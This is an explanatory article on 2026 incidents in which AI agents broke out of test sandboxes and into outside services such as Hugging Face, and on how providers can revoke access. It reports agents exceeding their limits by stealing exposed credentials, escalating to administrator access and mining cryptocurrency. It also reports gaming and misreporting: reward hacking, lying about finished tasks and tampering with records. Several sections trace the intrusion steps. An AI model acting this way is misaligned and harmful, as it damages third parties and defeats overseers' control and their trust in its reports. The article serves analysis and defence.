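# AI agents that hack or deceive to obtain computing power and API keys, and how providers can detect and stop them

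## What these agents are and what they run on

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The language model has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Because the loop runs by itself, an agent can take hundreds of steps without a person directing each one. People use agents to write software, book travel and answer customers' questions. In 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had entered computer systems without permission, most prominently those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

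Every agent needs access (accounts, passwords and keys) and compute (processors and time on them). The operator, the person or company that sets the agent to work, normally supplies both. An agent may get more than its operator supplied by hacking, deceiving somebody, or copying itself to a machine nobody assigned to it. It usually takes these resources from a provider (a company that supplies a model, a cloud server or an online platform) or from one of that provider's customers, so providers are often the best placed to notice such an agent and cut it off.

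The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises the definition by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They define an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, unlike a workflow, in which models follow a pattern that a programmer has fixed in advance. An engineer can list beforehand every system that a workflow will touch, but mostly can't do this for an agent.

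### A coding agent at work

Suppose a web shop's checkout page fails for customers in Norway. An engineer opens a coding agent, describes the fault and tells the agent to fix it. The agent's software sends this text, along with a list of available tools, to a company that runs a language model in its data centre. The model returns text requesting a tool that opens the file that calculates postage. Software on the engineer's laptop opens the file and sends its contents back. The model then requests an edit and a run of the shop's tests, and the process repeats until the tests pass or the engineer stops it.

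Chip Huyen's guide to agents, which Willison (2025) summarises in *Agents*, sorts tools into read-only actions, such as opening the postage file, and write actions, such as editing it. Read-only actions can be risky too, because a file the agent opens may contain a password.

On long jobs, text accumulates until it confuses the model or no longer fits in its input. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that the main loop then hands a single step to a fresh loop, which starts with only the text that step needs and reports back when finished. One request from the engineer may start a dozen loops, all running on the shop's account.

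The shop's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account so that the model's provider knows whom to charge. Unless the provider has added further checks, anyone who has the key can use whatever the account may use. Providers commonly charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes, often against usage credits that the customer has bought in advance. These charges pay for compute, or processor time, so someone who steals the key can use compute at the shop's expense.

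The coding agent probably holds other credentials too. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a token or a signing key. The engineer gave the agent some of these on purpose, including the one for the shop's code store, but others may have been left in files it can read. A careful operator runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should limit what the agent can reach. The operator also adds a monitor, an automated system that reads the agent's requests, reasoning or actions and raises alerts.

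This agent's model parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced, are stored in the provider's data centre. Its loop software is on the engineer's laptop and needs hardly any computing power. If somebody copied that software to another server, it would do nothing without a working key to a model.

### Who can switch the agent off

The shop's agent uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and is reached through an API. As long as the agent uses the shop's own account, the engineer can stop it by closing the program, the shop by deleting its key, and the provider by suspending the account. Disabling a credential is called revocation. Revoking the key stops the agent even if the loop software has spread to other machines, because every copy depends on the same key.

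If the agent runs on someone else's key, the customer on record is a victim who has probably never heard of the agent. The provider still receives everything the model reads and writes, but under the victim's name. The provider can still stop the agent by revoking the key, at least until the agent or the person behind it finds another, though this also cuts off the victim's legitimate business. The main difficulty becomes noticing the agent rather than stopping it.

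An agent does not need the model's provider if it has the model's parameters. These may come from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or from a stolen hosted model. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), citing that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release and that anyone with the technical access can remove its safeguards. If such a model runs on a machine the agent controls, meaning one where it holds administrator rights, there is no API key to revoke. The hardware still has an owner and needs electricity and a network connection, so the owner or the hosting company can turn it off once they know which machine it is.

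| | Company that provides the model | Company that provides the server | Online platforms the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model, operator's own account** | Sees requests, replies, spending and the real customer. Can revoke the key or suspend the account. | Sees the server's load, traffic and bill, and ordinarily not the model's reasoning. Can shut the server down. | See log-ins, messages and uploads. Can close accounts and remove content. |
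| **Hosted model, someone else's stolen key** | Sees requests and replies under the victim's name. Can revoke the key, at a cost to the victim. | Sees a small program making calls to an API. Can shut it down, though the program can run almost anywhere. | As above. |
| **Open-weight or stolen model, machine the agent controls** | Sees nothing and has no key to revoke. | Sees heavy processor use, traffic and whoever is paying. Can shut the machine down if it stands in the company's own data centre. | As above. |

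The platforms' column hardly changes, because a site that hosts code sees the same suspicious upload wherever the model runs and can delete it without anyone else's help. The model provider's column goes from the best view of all to none. In a commentary, *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026) argues that "pulling the plug" on an AI system involves several switches, and he wants parameters, credentials, money, compute and network access to stay separately revocable. That seems like the right way to think about the problem, whether or not the dates in his title are right.

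### What people mean by "rogue"

Newspapers called most of the agents in the 2026 incidents "rogue". The word conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether a person directed the act, whether the act served the assigned task, and whether anyone lost control.

A person can direct a task without directing everything an agent does during it, and much of the disagreement over the word "rogue" comes from confusing the two. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports a broad definition from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not explicitly set out. Tuquero gives the example of a man who told his AI assistant to book him a gym class. The agent booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym permitted and knocked another customer off the waiting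 list. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the word, who says that Anthropic's agents, which had broken into outside systems during tests, were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He is partly right, since Anthropic had set them a hacking exercise. But nobody had told them to attack those particular organisations, and the prompt had said there was no internet access.

The gym agent's conduct served its task, but it used unauthorised means, which are ways of pursuing a task that are forbidden or were never granted. A side goal is an aim that is not part of the assigned task and does not serve it, such as gathering computing power for later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reviewed that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and judged that the agents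 seemed intent on completing the task, or appearing to complete it, with no broader goal. Appearing to complete a task can amount to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. The distinction between unauthorised means and side goals matters in practice because an agent that steals a key to finish a job has no use for it afterwards, whereas a side goal of gathering resources has no obvious stopping point.

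Control over an agent comes in degrees. The Institute for Security and Technology uses a scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised, and it put the summer's incidents at Level 2. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* reserves the term "rogue deployment" for a model running without its safety measures, which is easier to shut down in a known data centre than on outside hardware. Someone may also be able to stop an agent but not know that it needs stopping. Ritika Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can control what they cannot see. Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, according to Tuquero, and OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could presumably have stopped them on any of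 those days had it known.

Experts also disagree about the incidents partly because they are asking these different questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers have largely seen a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, while security practitioners have largely seen companies that skipped basic precautions. The researchers are asking why the agents did it and the practitioners are asking why nothing stopped them, so both can be right. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the incidents primarily a security problem, but they say old security methods are not enough for agents that keep getting more capable.

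### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) classifies the acts themselves more finely, as breaking in, breaking out, full escape or insider infiltration. He wrote in October 2026 that agents had already done the first two, and that the other two remained hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery. The trickery is often social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access or approving an action. Breaking out means escaping a sandbox. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, because they first had to get online from a closed test environment. An agent can also do one without the other. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations without breaking out, because a misconfiguration had left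 their test environment connected to the internet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

Full escape is a much stronger condition, in which the agent runs on compute that neither its developer nor its operator can switch off. An agent might escape by self-replicating, which means setting up a working copy of its model and software on another machine. Researchers have tested self-replication in controlled experiments. Replication doesn't count as escape if the operator can still shut down the server running the copy.

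The idea of infiltration borrows from the security of organisations. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* defines an insider as someone who has been trusted with access to valuable things and exploits it. An agent in that position would not need to break in, and its credentials would be genuine, so checking them would not expose it.

### Three invented cases

*A key in a public file.* The web shop's agent reaches its spending limit halfway through the repair. While searching the web for help, it finds an API key that a stranger published by mistake and uses it to continue. No person directed this. It counts as unauthorised means because it served the task, and also as breaking in because finding a public key doesn't give the agent permission to use it. The engineer still has control because she can close the program, but if she only deletes the shop's own key, the agent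 keeps running on the stranger's key. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. The forum thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'* relays a Wired report that OpenAI's agent got into four accounts with credentials it had found exposed on the open web.

The engineer has given the agent the shop's card details so that it can renew a domain name. The tests run slowly on her laptop, so the agent rents a large server to speed them up. This is again a case of unauthorised means, though a mild one. It fits none of Sourbut's four types, because the agent broke into nothing and the shop can easily cancel the server. If the agent instead rents the server to keep a copy of itself running after the repair, it has a side goal. If it then locks the shop out of the account, and the copy runs on an open-weight model, it is well on the way to escape, although the hosting company can still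 shut the server down. In every version, the hosting company would at first see much the same thing, a paying customer with a new server, and it would have to ask the shop to find out which case it was dealing with.

An agent that steals API keys on a criminal's instructions is obeying its operator, who can stop it at any time, so "rogue" is the wrong word for it, though the theft still harms the keys' owners. If the criminal uses a hosted model, its provider can cut him off, but no model provider can do that if he runs an open-weight model on his own hardware. Even then, the agent hasn't escaped, because he can still shut it down.

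## Why an agent seeks access or compute it was not given

An agent may steal an API key because a person told it to, because the key helps with its task, or because it is pursuing a side goal. These explanations can overlap, and a single theft is rarely enough to tell which is right, but they predict different patterns.

If a person told the agent to take the access or compute, investigators should find the order in the text that the agent read. It is usually in the operator's instructions, though an outsider can also plant it in a web page or file that the agent will open. Investigators should also find that whatever the agent obtained went to that person, and that agents doing similar work for other people do not behave the same way.

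If an agent takes access or compute because it helps with a task, we would expect it to do so mostly when it is stuck and to stop once the task is over. We would also expect it to take something that addresses the obstacle, such as a password for a log-in page or a faster server for a slow test.

An agent with a side goal would acquire access or compute that its task did not need, on easy tasks as well as hard ones. It would keep what it took after the task ended and have reason to hide it from anyone who could take it back. But if the agent took things only when its task gave it a plausible reason, its behavior would look the same to an observer as that of an agent that was stuck.

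### The argument that resources serve most goals

The worry that machines will gather resources is older than the agents themselves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Neither was writing about language models. In outline, the argument runs:

1. The agent has a goal, and it chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance that goal.
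2. Compute, money and access to other systems make most goals easier to reach, whatever the goal happens to be.
3. So for most goals, acquiring resources is a useful intermediate step, even if the goal itself has nothing to do with them.
4. A sufficiently capable agent will work this out.
5. It will therefore try to acquire resources, including other people's, unless its goal or its circumstances give it a reason not to.

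Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent's intelligence is no reason to assume its goals are harmless. Omohundro, who made a similar argument about convergence, expected advanced systems to have drives toward such means unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

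Developers now train agents to keep working on one task for days, and such an agent behaves as if it had a goal for at least as long as the task lasts. This weakens one objection to the first premise, which is that a language model may have nothing as stable as a goal, since it continues text and its apparent aims can change with the wording of a prompt. Tuquero reports that Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly thinks models are getting better at pursuing goals coherently.

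It is less certain that an agent will try to acquire resources just because they would be useful. Renting or stealing a server takes time, may fail and may get the agent shut down, and the web shop's agent can fix a postage calculation without one. An agent with a limited goal soon has enough resources, unlike one told to make as much money as possible. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the argument. For an agent with randomly chosen desires, he found a bias towards options that leave more choices open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

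The phrase "most goals" is also a problem, because an agent's goals come from training and are not picked at random. Training can teach an agent to treat theft as off limits, which is the exception Omohundro allowed for, but it can also make an agent more inclined to grab resources than one with random goals would be. The argument is therefore a good reason to check whether agents grab resources, but it is little help in predicting how often they will do it or how far they will go, which depends on what training rewards.

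### Impossible tasks and long runs

The largest body of evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. The agents' instructions were to use only the intended flaw, and nobody had ordered them to attack Hugging Face.

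According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or about 22%, had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on an improvised message board where the agents traded ways to cheat, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. This roughly fits the explanation that agents seek extra access when they are stuck. It is also some evidence against a side goal, since an agent that wanted resources for their own sake would have wanted them on easy tasks too. However, agents with easy tasks finish early and have less time to do anything else, which may explain part of the difference.

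The share of agents that joined the message board also tended to rise with their reasoning budget. OpenAI varied these budgets and set some far higher than its customers can get. A longer run gives an agent more time to exhaust the honest approaches, but also more time to find the board by chance, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get, which encourage it to stay within bounds. If that result holds up, the agents were not very single-minded about getting access.

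### How training can reward cheating

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often a program that checks only the result, not how the model reached it. A model that exploits this is said to be reward hacking.

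If a broken tool makes a training task impossible, every honest attempt scores zero. If the model cheats and passes in one attempt out of a thousand, only that attempt scores above zero, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did there.

OpenAI found examples in the training records of the models behind the July incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator control of the machine, used it to change the time and also received a reward.

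Such an episode rewards a model for probing its surroundings when the normal tools fail, as well as for copying a particular library, so the model also learns a habit that is useful on many other tasks. OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. That trend supports the causal explanation but doesn't prove it, because the evidence doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the rewarded cheating. The outside investigators did not examine training, so this part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own review.

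Punishing every shortcut would be a poor solution. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history, and an engineer who asks an agent to repair a web shop may want it to do exactly that. Developers also cannot easily ensure that every training task is solvable, because at this scale some tools and connections will always be broken. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task: completing a spreadsheet from online documents without internet access. The agent tried to break into an internal software service to get online, but failed.

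Other companies' models behave similarly. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The transcript also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. Companies report much lower rates of cheating on ordinary work, which again suggests that difficulty triggers cheating.

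A task that looks simple to the person who sets it can still leave an agent stuck if, for example, a class is full or a file is unavailable. The gym booking that ended in a hack began with what Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls an innocuous request for a place in a sold-out class. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), relaying the New York Times, describes attempted break-ins that began with simple requests to retrieve data.

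### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" instead of doing the tasks, and that Hugging Face seemed a likely place to look.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research give a more complicated account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By their reconstruction, the agents had little need for solutions because they had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says the agents worked this out in less than four hours.

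The agents held back from submitting the flags they had calculated because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym. They concluded from it that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So hundreds of them tried to make a cheated flag look legitimate, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their calculated flags two days before the break-in.

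The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
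| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators found that about 60% of agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. These motives were hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt might contain information about the scorer or solutions. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore about emphasis, and OpenAI itself reports that agents tampered with their records to look honest. But Wijk and colleagues published counts for their version, which also implies a different fix. Removing the impossible tasks might have stopped agents that could already calculate the flags, while hiding the solutions better would not have.

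Tasks that cannot be solved as intended may be hard to identify. The investigators cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Only 22% of the tasks had gone unsolved by every model, so models may have cheated on some of the "solved" tasks as well.

The investigators had no time to check their counts of motives in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free. That model had also powered about 5% of the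 agents in the incident, and the investigators caught it making errors and judging the agents it reviewed too charitably.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the inquiry's questions. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential material from the published version, although the investigators say that, beyond what they flag in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the agents were trying to get a passing score.

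One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents put their peers ahead of their own tasks, running experiments that risked or ended those tasks purely to gather information for the others. In many cases other agents had recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure, but no person had asked for these experiments. Strictly defined, gathering this information was a side goal, and the investigators often found agents describing it as altruistic.

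This behavior can be read less dramatically. Many of these agents had concluded that their own tasks were already lost. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to an unapproved channel. Helping the group still meant helping other agents pass the same test. But the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials do look rather like what Omohundro and Bostrom described. Several agents reasoned that general-purpose capabilities would be useful to the group, whatever each member's task turned out to need.

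### Cases closer to a hunt for compute

The July agents mostly sought access rather than computing power. They took over a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, but mainly because it gave them a more convenient route to the internet. Computing power was more central in three other reported cases.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was building, tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. The researchers found out when a cloud firewall raised a burst of alerts early one morning. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but their training logs showed that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had also opened a remote connection to an outside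 address. According to the researchers, no prompt had requested any of this and the tasks did not require it.

Of the three cases, this one is the most likely to involve a side goal, because mining coins does nothing for a programming task. The researchers describe the events as "instrumental side effects", which implies that the mining served some further goal, but they do not name one. They quote none of the agent's reasoning from the episode and do not say who would have received the coins. The logs show that the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, but not whether it was after money, was repeating a pattern from its training text, or had run downloaded software that contained a miner.

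The law firm Allens says in *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) that the agent had worked out that more computing power would help it do its job. Nothing in the researchers' account supports this. Mining uses up computing power, and the team had already provided the processors for training. ROME's actions were outside its task, so they do not fit the definition of unauthorised means very well, but calling them a side goal would assume a purpose that nobody has shown.

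Dan Lahav, a cofounder of the AI security company Irregular, has described an agent at an unnamed Californian company that became "hungry" for computing power, seized network resources and caused a critical system to collapse. The story seems to be public only at second hand, for instance on Rankiteo, a site that summarises cyber attacks. Without the agent's task, instructions or logs, it is impossible to tell whether the agent had too big a job for its machine or was hoarding processors for later, and "hungry" could describe either. The first explanation is likelier, given how the better-documented cases turned out.

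80,000 Hours recounts a smaller and much clearer case from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to solve a problem with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5, and a password for an account that provided access to it, but the account had run out of credits. The agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scorer tested only the output. It then searched online for a free AI model and used that.

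This was a mild example of unauthorised means. The agent broke an instruction about how to do the job, but the model it used was free, and it took no more than the job needed. The situation is also common, because operators routinely give agents a limited budget. 80,000 Hours argues that an agent in mid-2026 might want extra compute mainly because it raises the chance of finishing the task and earning the approval that training rewards. Providers therefore have reason to watch what an agent does when its credits run out.

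METR's report covered 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The report drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That assessment predates the July break-in and covers only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would miss an agent that hid a side goal well.

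## How agents broke into outside services in 2026

OpenAI's agents began their break-in at Hugging Face with credentials they found exposed on the open web. Less than two days after finding them, the agents had administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that serve its users. This is the best-documented case of its kind because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators all published accounts. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had admitted to smaller break-ins by their own models.

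### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI wanted to know how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. This second model, which OpenAI never intended to release, powered nearly all the agents in the attack.

On 7 July, researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access.

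OpenAI had deliberately switched off its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because these filters would have hidden how much the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that steer customers' agents away from harm, and the second model that can review a risky action before it happens. OpenAI already had monitors reading the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That left the sandbox as almost the only barrier between the agents and outside systems.

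### How isolated agents came to share information

OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other and from the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to the same internal package server, which could fetch packages from the internet. This shared server created a possible route around both restrictions.

Agents in training had discovered this two months earlier. On 12 May, one of them left a note on the server asking for a file it was missing. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet. In late June, some gained administrator control of it. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and resumed testing on 7 July.

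By 8 July, agents were online again and had found more flaws in the server, including some its maker did not know about. That evening, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Some agents directed others. One inherited the notes of the agent that had founded the board and, by the investigators' rough estimate, sent about a fifth of all assignments on 9 July. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or asking others to wait, but these did not always work. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work, so the agents' own word for themselves,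 "swarm", probably overstates how well they coordinated.

### From exposed tokens to administrator access

The agents first needed credentials to get into Hugging Face. On the morning of 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face user tokens, which work much like API keys, in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. The tokens allowed both reading and uploading. The agent checked them and posted them to the message board, where any other agent could pick them up. OpenAI counted 14 working tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials from the same search. Neither account explains the difference.

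A user token does not give access to Hugging Face's internal systems, but early on 11 July an agent used upload permission and a flaw in the company's software to obtain some of its production credentials. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later.

That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a production worker, one of the machines that process users' datasets. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part overall. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together.

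On 12 July, agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code store and internal messaging, along with dozens of API keys for other companies' services. They used a credential for Hugging Face's private network to reach code that was inaccessible from outside. By the end, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached its products.

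Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but a large share of them, including the main coordinators, had already stopped running simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why, but their best guess is that an outside process killed the agents. If so, luck may have limited the damage.

The 14 tokens alone would have given the agents access to little more than 14 users' accounts, and the agents also relied heavily on software flaws. But credentials made the intrusion spread, because the systems that agents entered held keys to other systems, and reusing a key takes far less skill than breaking in. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential it had taken from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

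Stolen credentials can also outlast the agent that stole them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. This was part of a separate campaign against OpenAI's own research systems, in which agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

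### Other people's accounts and machines

On 9 July, one of the agents took control of a container, an isolated part of a computer, that a customer was renting from Modal. It was looking for solutions to its task and found none, but other agents went on to use the container throughout the attack to run programs, send requests to other services and break into Hugging Face.

The agents got in easily because the customer had let "anyone on the internet" run code in its sandboxes without logging in, according to Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even so, the agents were using compute that someone else had rented. The 41 workers at Hugging Face are another example.

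According to OpenAI (2026), the agents got into four outside accounts. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. The storage account was at a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents found the account's credentials in a public archive of pasted text, and kept stolen credentials and attack material in the account from 9 to 13 July.

OpenAI's agents had done something similar on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed tokens to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. Both this and the July incident used little compute. Neither was an escape, because the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's hardware.

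### What the agents left alone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the lockout, reported no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications its users host. The company also checked its published software and found it clean. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related hacking test. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected, and Modal says its platform was also unaffected.

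Agents copied rows from a private dataset into a public one and uploaded a private test archive to a public repository in encrypted pieces. They held working keys to Hugging Face's code and internal messaging but took far less than they could have, and most of what they looked for related to a test. An intruder with the same access who wanted to sell data or sabotage software could have done much more harm, so the short list of stolen datasets is a poor measure of how serious the break-in was.

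### Break-ins during other companies' tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have got online. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest from April, Claude broke into a total of three real organisations. Each of the six was a hacking exercise against a made-up company, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open. The usual filters were off, as they had been at OpenAI.

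Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop, and in two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

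Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It thought it needed a phone number to open an account there, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. These all failed, but it then found a way to open the account without a number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to gain further access. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026.

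An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the application was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This low rate mostly reflects how rarely a test led Claude to a real system that it could break into. It is more significant that only one of the six runs ended with the model stopping because the target was real. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four cases from that search, all in tests built by the same partner.

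Other developers' models also attacked outside systems during Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another company after Irregular had "inadvertently" given the model internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the company's internal systems, according to a source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular blamed the same fault as in Anthropic's case and denied any "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" in a statement carried in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target in another of Irregular's tests.

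Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies in May, again in tests that Irregular ran. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model ended each intrusion once it determined the company was real. Google had known about the cases since July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

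A milder case involved Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It escaped a sandbox made by the UK's AI Security Institute, reached the open internet and downloaded the answers to its test. The news came from Frontier Security, the American firm that ran the test, not from Moonshot. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) notes that the model hacked nobody, and The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) adds that it did not try to enter other companies' websites. Under the earlier classification, this was a sandbox escape but not a break-in to an outside service.

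### Cases outside hacking tests

The Australian gym booking was an errand, not a hacking test, and no laboratory had told the agent to attack anything. This makes the case more relevant to ordinary users than most of the larger cases.

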